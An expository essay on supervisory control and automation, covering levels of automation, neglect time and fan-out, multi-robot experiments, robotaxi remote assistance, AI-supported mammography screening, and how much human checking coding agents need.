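# How automation changes how often people must intervene

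## Handing work to a machine, and what counts as an intervention

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system doing independently what a human formerly did. Examples include autopilots, infusion pumps, cruise control, chemical plant controllers and software agents that write code. Someone usually remains responsible for the result and has to instruct the machine, check on it and sometimes take the work back. As machines improve, people need to do this less often. They then have time for other things, but they also get less practice and may lose track of what the machine is doing, which matters when it fails. Researchers have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, at first mainly in aircraft and process plants and later in robots, cars and AI agents.

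### The two loops of supervisory control

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which a machine acts on the world while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain that a human supervisor gives general directives to subordinates, who turn them into detailed actions and report a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer replaces the subordinates.

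*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) describes two control loops in a system of one person and one distant robot. A control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring a situation and acting on it. In the lower loop, the robot reads its sensors, combines the readings with the operator's latest input and moves. In the upper loop, the operator sees the robot's status on a screen, interprets it and uses a set of controls to send new input. A failure in one loop is likely to cause a failure in the other.

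One example is an experimental manipulator arm from the late 1970s, developed through research into undersea work, that removes a nut from a bolt. The operator guides the arm to the nut, records the position and starts a program. The arm grips the nut, gives it half a turn and pulls. If the resistance exceeds a preset force, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm goes back, lets go and turns again. Otherwise, the nut is free and the program ends. This cycle of turning and pulling is the lower loop, which runs without the operator. The upper loop closes when the operator starts the program, presses the stop button or pulls on the control stick to move the arm by hand.

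Sheridan and Hennessy reserve the strict sense of supervisory control for machines like this one, which respond to fresh information from the world under a general authorisation. The looser sense also covers a computer that only expands a command into detailed movements, without checking the outcome. The two can look alike to the operator, who sees and acts through the computer in both cases, but they differ greatly in how long they can safely be left unattended. One person can run several machines by closing the upper loop with each in turn while the others work unattended. A machine's neglect time is how long it can work this way before its performance falls below an acceptable level.

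Off-loading means giving a machine physical or mental work that a person would otherwise do. The arm takes over the physical work of gripping, turning and pulling. In air traffic control, the work is mental. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, describes pressure to let software look for potential collisions and alert the controller, who would otherwise monitor and steer the traffic continuously. The controller would hand over the watching and predicting, and Sheridan asks whether there will be time, when an alert comes, to drop some unrelated task, understand the situation, decide and contact the aircraft.

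### Stages, levels and the degree of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* presents their proposal as a reply to the common notion that a system either is automated or isn't, and adds that the original paper was not intended to guide designers.

Sheridan's later version of the scale has nine steps. At step one the computer gives no help. At step two it offers many ways of doing the task, at step three it ranks them, and at step four it recommends one. At step five it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at step six it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At step seven it acts and then reports to the person, at step eight it acts and reports only if asked, and at step nine it acts and ignores the person altogether.

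The move from step five to step six has the most effect on how often people must act. Step five requires a person to approve each action, while step six lets the machine act unless the person vetoes it, so an action can go ahead with no input. The veto is useful only if the person is watching.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capabilities and surroundings. For example, the same coding agent can be set to stop before each command or to work through the night.

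The scale also says little about which part of a task the machine does. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens supplied that in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of authority. In a hospital, the possibilities might look like this:

| Stage | Machine with little authority | Machine with much authority |
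|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Highlights abnormal readings among all the others | Shows only the readings its software selects |
| Analysing it | Lists possible diagnoses | Gives one diagnosis |
| Choosing an action | Lists possible treatments | Selects the treatment |
| Carrying it out | Pump delivers a dose once a nurse confirms it | Pump delivers and adjusts doses without confirmation |

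The rows are largely independent. For example, a computer might make the diagnosis and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor, or the doctor might make the diagnosis and a computer automatically choose the treatment.

Stage and level together give the degree of automation. A system is more automated if it has more authority at the same stage, the same authority at a later stage, or more authority at a later stage. We can score authority as 0 for manual, 1 for little and 2 for much, and write each system as four numbers in the order of the stages. A monitor that highlights abnormal readings and lists possible diagnoses is (1, 1, 0, 0). A system that highlights the readings, gives a single diagnosis and lists treatments is (1, 2, 1, 0), which clearly ranks higher.

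Some pairs of systems can't be ranked. For example, (0, 2, 0, 0) is a program that issues a diagnosis and stops there, while (0, 0, 1, 0) is a program that takes the doctor's diagnosis and lists treatments. The diagnostic program has more authority, but the treatment program works at a later stage. To rank them, we would need to know how much a step of authority in diagnosis counts relative to one in treatment, and nobody knows that. The numbers at each stage only show order, so we also can't say that (0, 2, 0, 0) is twice as automated as (0, 1, 0, 0).

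### Kinds of intervention

An intervention is any input a person gives a running automated system. Sheridan and Hennessy use the word more narrowly. They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning. In their sense, a supervisor intervenes only when breaking into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, handle an emergency by hand, or make repairs. They count adjusting a controller's target while the controller keeps working as monitoring. The broad sense is better for measuring how often a machine needs people, because it includes adjustments and approvals, which also interrupt whatever else the person was doing.

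Planned instructions start a machine or give it its next goal. In an experiment by Crandall and Cummings, participants sent simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects, and gave each robot its destination by dragging an icon across a map. The screen then showed the path the robot would take, which the participant could redraw with the mouse. Redrawing the path is a correction, because the robot keeps the task and the person changes how it proceeds. Another correction is pressing "door open" in an elevator when a late passenger arrives, which Sheridan and Hennessy give as an example of supervisory control at its simplest.

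An approval lets a proposed action go ahead. By default, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, requires approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

In a takeover, the person resumes the task the machine was doing. Takeovers can be partial, and people can misjudge how much they have taken over. Sheridan cites the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot flying wanted to descend faster but selected an autopilot mode that started a climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which switched the automatic throttle into a mode that does not control airspeed. None of the three crew members watching noticed the switch. The pilot had knowingly taken over the flight path but did not realize that the speed was now under manual control too, and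 the aircraft sank until it struck the seawall.

It also matters whether the person or the machine starts an intervention. In the maze experiment, the software prompted participants by lighting an indicator beside a robot's button, for example when the robot had reached its destination or was carrying an object without orders to leave. If the indicator was off, the software had classed the robot's progress as satisfactory, and a participant who disagreed had to step in unprompted.

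Carmakers divide the work in the same way. *Do you trust me?*, a study of how drivers respond to automated evasive manoeuvres, describes the levels of automation defined by the Society of Automotive Engineers. With partial automation (Level 2), the car helps with steering and speed while the driver supervises, ready to resume control at any moment. The driver must be paying attention to take over unprompted. With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may stop supervising, within the conditions the system can handle, but must respond when the system requests a takeover. The system can make that request only if it detects that it needs help.

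Drivers still have difficulty taking back control when they choose the moment themselves. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* examined drivers who took back control when they wanted to overtake. Their lane position and speed varied more than they should have throughout the manoeuvre. The study attributes this to incomplete situation awareness, meaning that the drivers did not fully grasp what was happening and what would come next.

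Sorting interventions this way avoids a misleading total. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and AI agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users moved towards automatic approval but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual, and the agent paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. A single count of inputs would combine the fall in approvals with the rise in interventions that people started themselves.

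### In, on and out of the loop

A popular shorthand places the person "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gives the usual military definitions. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and uses force while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without human input. On Sheridan's scale, step five puts the person in the loop, step six on it and step nine out of it.

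A person on the loop may have little chance to intervene. The US Army's C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Human Rights Watch quotes the military analyst Peter Singer as saying that its operator has half a second to override it, and that few operators will challenge the machine. The organisation therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop, whatever the official label.

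The label also depends on which task the loop covers. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to obstructions ahead. The same driver is in the loop if the task is driving the car, including steering and deciding to switch the system on, but on the loop if the task is only managing speed and distance. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, concludes that the Department of Defense should stop judging AI by these terms. This seems right as an objection to using the loop as a legal standard, and the C-RAM example supports it. The terms still work for everyday description, provided the speaker says which task they mean.

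Psychologists use "out of the loop" differently, to describe a person who has stopped taking part in a task and lost track of it. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of partially automated cars, defines it as a temporary disengagement from both controlling and monitoring. A driver whose thoughts wander while the car steers is out of the loop in this sense, even though their assigned role is on the loop. That mental state, more than the official role, affects what happens when the car hands back control.

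### Borderline cases

A glance at a display is not an intervention, since the machine receives no input. It does take time. Crandall and Cummings include in interaction time the time an operator needs to get oriented and decide what to do, as well as the time needed to enter the input. A look that ends in a command is therefore part of the cost of that intervention. A look that ends in "all fine" appears in no count of interventions, and a nuclear plant operator might spend a whole shift on such looks. Low numbers of interventions can thus go with a heavy demand on attention. (A car that tracks the driver's eyes by camera is an odd exception, because there the glance itself is an input.)

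A reflexive click on "approve" counts as an intervention, because the machine was waiting and continued only when the person responded. Anthropic uses the term approval fatigue for the habit people develop, after enough prompts, of no longer paying close attention to what they are approving. If the definition required thought, nobody could count interventions from a log, and the count would no longer include every time the machine stopped for a person. It is better to count the click and remember that it may involve no judgement. A high number of approvals therefore shows that the machine depends on a person, but not whether that person is exercising control.

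Redesigning a machine after a failure is the hardest case to classify. *Let Me Take Over*, an article on human control of AI, notes that in a wider sense the loop can span a system's whole life, including development, and DiNapoli complains that talk of the loop ignores this upstream human work. We don't count redesign as an intervention, because our definition covers only input to a running system. An engineer who changes a working robot's speed limit is giving it an instruction, but rewriting its navigation software in the workshop makes it a somewhat different robot. Keeping redesign separate also lets us ask clearly whether it reduces the need for interventions. However, the count can understate how much human work a machine needs. For example, a delivery robot may run for a week without input because a team of engineers spent the previous month on its software.

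## What sets how often a machine needs a person

How often a machine needs a person depends on how long it can work alone and how long each intervention takes. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) introduced the standard way to combine these two times. Researchers still use it to choose how many robots or drones to give one operator, although operators often manage fewer than the formulas allow.

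### The neglect curve

Olsen and Goodrich start with an imaginary robot in a field of trees and rocks. The user gives it a compass direction and a distance. It drives until it has covered the distance or reached an obstacle, then stops and waits. They measure its effectiveness at any moment by how fast it approaches its target.

On a single leg of the journey, the robot's effectiveness stays level until it stops, then drops to zero. When it stops varies from leg to leg, so the average over many legs declines gradually. The neglect curve plots this average against the time since the user last attended to the robot. Neglect time ends where the curve falls to the lowest effectiveness the user will accept.

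The user chooses the threshold for acceptable effectiveness, so the same robot can need attention more or less often. Suppose robots run for ten minutes on average before stopping, with a standard deviation of two minutes. About 84% are still moving after eight minutes, and half are after ten. A user who wants average effectiveness to stay above 84% must return after eight minutes, while one who will accept half can stay away for ten.

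Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. Enlarging the field doesn't change the curve if the trees are equally dense, but packing them closer together makes the robot stop sooner. Driving more slowly lengthens neglect time because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This doesn't help if the aim is to reach the target quickly, so a long neglect time alone doesn't show that a robot is good.

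A machine's performance does not always fall as it goes longer without input. The roboticist Sycara (2016) reports that delaying input to a swarm of robots can improve its performance, an effect known as neglect benevolence. An operator who steps in early can therefore make the swarm perform worse.

### From two times to a workload

An operator who attends to a robot for its interaction time (IT) and then leaves it for its neglect time (NT) completes one cycle, which lasts IT + NT. Attention demand is the share of the cycle that the operator spends on the robot:

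attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the operator's time, so it is the inverse:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT

Each cycle contains one intervention, so each robot needs 1 / (IT + NT) interventions per unit of time.

If a robot can run for nine minutes after each one-minute intervention, it needs help six times an hour and takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so one operator can run ten robots. The table compares this starting point with two possible results of an upgrade. All the numbers are invented.

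| | IT (minutes) | NT (minutes) | Interventions per robot per hour | Fan-out | Interventions per hour by a fully occupied operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 1 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Runs longer alone | 1 | 19 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Runs longer, but each intervention is harder | 3 | 19 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 20 |

Raising neglect time to 19 minutes halves how often each robot needs help and doubles fan-out. But if the employer then doubles the number of robots, the operator still intervenes 60 times an hour. Fan-out multiplied by the interventions per robot equals 1/IT, so a fully occupied operator's rate of intervention depends only on how long each intervention takes. If the employer keeps the team at ten robots, the operator intervenes 30 times an hour and has half the time free for other work. The same arithmetic applies to a programmer running several coding agents.

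The formula for fan-out assumes that a robot keeps working while the operator attends to it. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) allows for robots that stop by replacing IT + NT with activity time, which is NT plus whatever part of IT the robot spends working. A driver interacts with a car almost constantly while it moves, so the car's activity time is hardly longer than its interaction time, and its fan-out is about one. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup but may then run for months, so its fan-out is very high. In the worked example, fan-out drops only from 10 to 9 if the robots stop for their minute of help.

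Interaction time is hard to measure because the operator spends most of it thinking. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving the operator a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and using performance on it to estimate how much time the robot leaves free. In *Plan or not* (2014), participants solved puzzles while they worked with a remote search-and-rescue robot. Fan-out, the estimated number of robots one operator can handle, was 2.30 when the robot could plan and 1.66 when it could not. Planning therefore reduced attention demand from 60% to about 43%, but added less than one robot per operator.

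### Why the remaining cases are harder

The second row of the table assumes that interventions stay as short as before. This is optimistic, because designers tend to automate the easy problems first. A robot that can steer around trees no longer needs help with them, so the operator is left with the problems the software couldn't solve. If those take three minutes each, fan-out falls to about 7. The operator can then run fewer robots than before the upgrade, even though each one needs help less than half as often.

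Removing easy cases can't by itself lower fan-out from 10 to 7. The operator originally gave one minute of help for every nine minutes of running. If the software took over the easy cases, and the hard ones took no longer and came up no more often than before, the help needed per minute of running couldn't increase. The average intervention would get longer, but fan-out would stay at 10 or rise. Fan-out can drop to 7 only if the hard cases take longer or come up more often than they used to.

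This could happen in a few ways. The operator now has 19 minutes of events to catch up on instead of nine. The owner may also send a more capable robot into rougher terrain. A more sophisticated robot can also be harder to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich imagine one that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that attention demand would rise.

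### Waiting, switching and stepping in early

A fan-out of 10 also requires the ten robots to need help one after another, each just as the operator finishes with the last, but real robots get stuck at irregular times. Suppose the one minute of help and the nine minutes of running unattended are only averages, and the actual times vary randomly (exponentially, as in the simplest queueing models). With ten robots, the operator is then busy 83% of the time, and a stuck robot waits an average of two minutes before getting help. On average, about 7.5 robots are running unattended, instead of nine. Adding more robots brings that average closer to nine but never above it, because the operator can finish only about one intervention a minute.

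Estimates based on averages leave out waiting times and simultaneous alerts. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed while learning each of four tasks. Ten robots would take up 8.5% of one operator's time on the least demanding task and 30.8% on the most demanding, but the paper warns that these averages put no limit on how long robots might wait or how many might need help at once. *FleetScape* (2026) used the fan-out formula to choose fleet sizes for a drone inspection study. In pilot tests, each drone needed input about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control, for example after a collision warning, took about 38 seconds, including five to grasp the situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could run about seven drones. Because such an estimate is rough, the study sensibly tested several fleet sizes: 5, 10 and 15.

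Switching between machines takes time as well. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands. They expect the first two parts to take longer as the team grows, because the operator has more robots to compare and more situations to keep in mind. Software can choose the robot for the operator, but it may choose badly. They compare this to a security guard's screen, which could miss a fast intruder if it showed each camera in turn, or fill with waving trees during a storm if it showed whichever camera detected the most movement.

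In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested whether software should direct an operator's attention. In their first experiment, 30 people searched for disaster victims with six simulated robots, which sometimes failed and needed rescuing. Participants had no alarms, a panel showing every failed robot, or one alarm at a time in order of arrival. They took a total of 933 seconds per session to notice failures with the full panel, 1,120 with single alarms and 1,210 with no alarms. During this time, a robot waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it failed, even if the operator is free to help. The number of victims found did not differ significantly.

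The second experiment used eight robots and failures of varying difficulty. One group of sessions presented the quickest repair first, which is provably the best order for completing the most repairs. The number of victims found again did not differ from sessions with the full panel, although this order should have done better. Participants with the full panel overlooked more victims than those who saw single alarms in order of arrival, but marked fewer false ones. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people may switch tasks more efficiently when they choose to do so themselves.

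Simulation results are more favourable. In *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest team one person could manage always equalled or exceeded the fan-out estimate. The results may disagree partly because "managing" a robot can mean different things. In the queueing example, an eleventh robot still adds a little useful work, so a mission can benefit from a team larger than fan-out if some waiting is acceptable. Waiting isn't acceptable if the robot might be damaged or block a road.

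People also step in before they need to. Olsen and Wood at first measured neglect time without an operator, by placing a robot at random, giving it a goal and timing how long it made progress. These times were much longer than the ones they saw in actual use. Videotapes showed users redirecting robots that were heading for a dead end, well before they got stuck, which is often good judgement. Users also set short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots to solve small problems themselves, and this wastes some of the robots' ability. Both habits shorten the time an operator leaves a robot alone.

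### The maze experiment

Crandall and Cummings examined how these effects combine in a maze experiment. Twelve people, ten of them students, each completed six eight-minute sessions with teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots. Before a robot could pick up an object, the participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying something in a video feed. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze when the session ended.

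Participants collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, then the number levelled off. The larger teams reached objects deeper in the maze, but they brought out only about three more objects than teams of two and lost more robots. Some participants misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long it would take to find a city, and others sent in too many robots near the end. The best team size was between four and six.

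Interaction time was only about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, but participants got worse at choosing which robot to help. Crandall and Cummings used simulations to estimate the best choice at each point, and participants made that choice less often as the team grew. The basic formula doesn't account for this decline, since it assumes that the operator always attends to the right robot at the right time.

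Neglect time rose sharply with team size, even though the robots were the same. Participants micromanaged when they had two robots, changing a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly, but when they had eight they left each robot alone until it arrived. The robots in larger teams also had further to travel, which accounts for some of the difference.

As a result, the formula gave a different fan-out for each team size. It predicted fewer robots than people could handle when it used measurements from teams of two or four robots, but its predictions from teams of six or eight fell within the observed range. The formula tends to overestimate when researchers measure the robot without its operator, as Olsen and Wood first did, and it can underestimate when the operator they observe has too little to do.

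Crandall and Cummings also tested a version of the formula that adds waiting time to interaction time. Its predictions were more consistent but too low. One reason may be that waiting delays the robot without occupying the operator. In the queueing example, counting the two-minute wait as interaction time would cut fan-out from 10 to 4, even though an operator with ten robots still has some free time.

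The experiment was small, and Crandall and Cummings say its results do not generalise to real robots. For example, the simulated robots always had exact data on their own location. The experiment is better evidence of how people's behaviour distorts the measurements than of how many real robots one person can run.

### What the robot can do and what the operator believes

Neglect time, as measured in use, mixes the robot's ability with the operator's opinion of it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long the robot can operate by itself from how long the operator estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between ability and estimate grows. In the study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the paper's new model was more accurate.

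The earlier numbers show why it matters whether an operator underestimates or overestimates how long a robot can run. If a robot needs one minute of help and can then run for 19, one operator can look after at most 20 robots. An operator who believes it can run for only nine minutes will return too early and can look after just ten. If an operator with 20 robots believes each can run for 30 minutes, each robot stands idle for 11 minutes before the operator comes back, so only about 13 are working at any moment. This operator has plenty of free time to help the idle robots but doesn't know they need it.

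If this is right, improving a robot may do little until its operator learns what it can now do. Showing operators the robot's real limits could raise fan-out without changing the robot. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reaches a similar conclusion from three experiments. The number of robots one person could manage depended on how well the robots' ability matched the person's way of dividing attention, not on autonomy alone. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) again found the new model more accurate than two older ones, in a different test environment.

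Perkins also studied commands given to groups of robots. The basic formula assumes one interaction per robot, so it doesn't hold when one command directs twenty robots. Group commands let one person run larger teams but make it harder to see and direct each robot. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) notes that Olsen and Wood's simulated search teams gained little from adding robots beyond about eight, while its own work with large swarms indicated that some tasks may have no such plateau.

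### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a large commercial test of these ideas. When a car can't resolve a situation, a remote worker can give it information or suggest what to do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the latest published ratio of remote workers to vehicles. In February 2026, the company had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

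By November, the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles, all of which Waymo recalled that month, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). There would be one agent for every 64 vehicles only if Waymo still had 70 agents.

Even the February ratio counts the whole fleet, including cars that are parked or charging, so it isn't a fan-out. Waymo's vehicles drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If we assume they averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 were moving at once, or about 23 for each agent on duty. The 70 agents on duty are those on shift at one time, and keeping that many on shift around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40-hour weeks.

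The ratio is weak evidence of how often the cars need help. Suppose each request takes an agent one minute. If all 70 agents were constantly busy, they would handle 4,200 requests an hour, or one for every six miles driven. If they were busy a tenth of the time, they would handle one for every 57 miles. A company that wants quick answers has to keep some agents idle, as the queueing example shows, so the true figure could be anywhere in this range or beyond it.

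The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, although they have this information. Markey argues that frequent help would undermine their claims about autonomy, but that depends on the kind of help. At most of the companies, staff advise the car while it continues to drive itself, but Tesla's staff can take over and drive it remotely at up to ten miles an hour. A car that often needs to be told whether a road is closed is less independent than one that rarely does, but it still does nearly all the driving.

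It also matters who notices the problem. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Waymo's agents as "overseeing" the fleet, but Waymo says they only respond to requests and do not continuously monitor the cars. Each agent can then serve many more vehicles, because nobody spends time watching cars that are doing well. As with Level 3 cars, though, help comes only if the car detects the problem. The November recalls followed cases in which robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, which are mistakes a car can make without requesting help.

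A machine can ask a person for help and still make a mistake, and a count of requests would include that case as an ordinary intervention. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo says its cars can reject advice from these workers.

Expanding to new places can bring back problems that a company had already solved elsewhere. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars keep encountering unexpected situations they have no set response for. A new city can therefore shorten neglect time even if the software has improved since last year. The fleet's average neglect time then depends partly on how quickly the company enters new cities.

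### What miles per disengagement hides

An older measure, from road tests with a person behind the wheel, is miles driven per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automated system gives up control or the test driver takes it back. This measure is a rough neglect time, expressed as a distance.

This figure has the same weaknesses as any neglect time measured in use. A company can raise it by testing on empty highways, just as the robot in the field runs longer among fewer trees. A nervous test driver lowers it by taking over early, and an overconfident one raises it. Companies' cars can therefore be compared by this figure only if the roads and the drivers' instructions are similar.

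The distance between disengagements also leaves out interaction time. A car that stops safely and waits for its driver counts as one disengagement, and so does a car that needs a correction within a second to avoid a crash. If engineers remove the easy cases, the distance can double while the remaining disengagements are, on average, more dangerous or take longer to resolve.

Disengagement counts leave out remote assistance when the car stays in control. A taxi that asks for advice every ten miles and follows it without handing over the driving could go 100,000 miles with no disengagements, even though it needed a person 10,000 times.

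## The case for needing people less often

A machine that needs help half as often isn't automatically worth more to the people who run it. We can set out the usual case for reducing interventions as four premises:

1. The machine does the routine part of the work at least as well as a person.
2. The same amount of work therefore needs a person less often.
3. Each intervention costs more than its own length, because people must get their bearings and then resume what they left.
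4. People can put the freed time and effort to better use elsewhere.

If all four premises are true, needing people less often is a gain for as long as the automation works. The argument covers only routine performance, meaning how well person and machine do together during that time. It would still hold without the third premise, but that premise makes the gain larger and gives a reason to care about the number of interventions as well as their total length.

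### Reading mammograms with one radiologist instead of two

Breast cancer screening is a good test of the argument because much of it is routine. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. Radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

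The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas. A person still looked at every mammogram, and the risk score mostly determined which ones got a second reader.

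Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report these results:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

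Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. They found one cancer for every 181 readings, compared with one for every 419 with double reading. The higher detection rate came with almost no increase in false alarms. Subtracting the cancers from the recalls gives 772 women with false alarms in the AI group and 765 in the other group.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, since some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore counted the cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to rule out an increase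 of 20% or more, and it did. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but by our calculation only about 11 fewer were found afterwards. On these figures, most of the extra cancers would have surfaced after the trial's follow-up ended, or perhaps never. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the hopeful view that finding them was a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But cancers that had not yet invaded surrounding tissue also rose, from 45 to 68. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor the detection of harmless cancers.

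The first premise requires only that the new arrangement does the job at least as well as the old one, and it did on the outcomes MASAI measured. But the trial compared one radiologist and a computer with two radiologists, so it supports automating only the second reading. The software's scores also determined which cases were routine, so if it gave a cancer a low score, only one person would have the chance to notice. The results include any such mistakes, which is a good reason to test the whole arrangement instead of the software alone.

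In other medical tasks, automation can improve results without reducing the need for a doctor. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 colonoscopies in which software pointed out possible growths during the examination. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with this help and 40.4% without it, but a doctor still had to carry out the whole examination.

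In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4, an older language model, and 74% without it, which is no meaningful difference. The model alone scored 92%. This suggests that an accurate model doesn't necessarily make its user accurate. It also weakens the case for involving a doctor in every diagnosis, because the doctors' involvement seems to have lowered the score. However, the trial used written case descriptions, and with a real patient someone must first work out which facts are relevant.

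### Driverless mine trucks

The premise is also plausible for heavy, repetitive physical work in a controlled place. Rio Tinto runs driverless haul trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia, supervised from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. In *Rio Tinto's autonomous haul trucks achieve one billion tonne milestone* (2018), the company estimates that each of these trucks ran about 700 hours more in 2017 than a conventional truck, or an extra 8% of the year, at around 15% lower cost. Much of this extra time comes from not having to stop for drivers' meals or shift changes.

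The company also reported no injuries attributable to the driverless trucks since it began using them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company made the attribution itself and serious accidents are rare on any one site. But the main safety benefit is clear without statistics, because a rollover can't hurt a driver who isn't in the cab, even if driverless trucks roll over just as often. Mechanics and the crews of other vehicles still work around the trucks and could be hurt.

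The announcement has no figures for physical strain. Drivers of these trucks sit through long shifts in a vibrating cab, so they probably benefit physically when they no longer have to. The output figures deserve some caution because they don't come from a randomised trial, and a company may well put its new trucks where the roads and the ore suit them best.

### Does the same work need less of a person?

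Software development shows that the gap between the first premise and the second can be large. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review the code AI generates. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October 2026, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's AI models, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole.

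If every change used to need a person, a drop to 88% would be a small saving, and it would disappear if the developers made 14% more changes. This makes the second premise look weak.

DeepMind's 88% is good evidence that people remain involved in most changes, but it counts only whether a person took part, not how many hours they saved. An engineer who used to spend a day writing a change and now spends ten minutes directing an agent would count the same in both cases. A similar measure would have missed the reduction in work in MASAI. A radiologist read every mammogram in the AI group, so the share of examinations that needed a person stayed at 100%, while the number of readings fell by 44%.

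Checking agents' work can also take up the time they save. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at the AI company OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Their success rate ranged from 79% for checks on training runs to 25% for complex code that runs finished models.

Take a task that would occupy a person for three hours. Someone has to check the agent's result, and if it is wrong, do the task from scratch. With a 46% success rate and a half-hour check, the task takes an average of 2.1 hours of human time, a saving of nearly a third. If the check takes an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, and the person would have done better to work alone. In general, delegating saves time only if

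checking time < success rate × time to do the task by hand

For the three-hour task, the longest worthwhile check is about 2 hours 20 minutes at a 79% success rate, but only 45 minutes at 25%. This calculation assumes that checks catch every error and that failed attempts are worthless. Delegation is more attractive if a half-finished attempt is useful, as it often is, and less attractive if a check misses an error.

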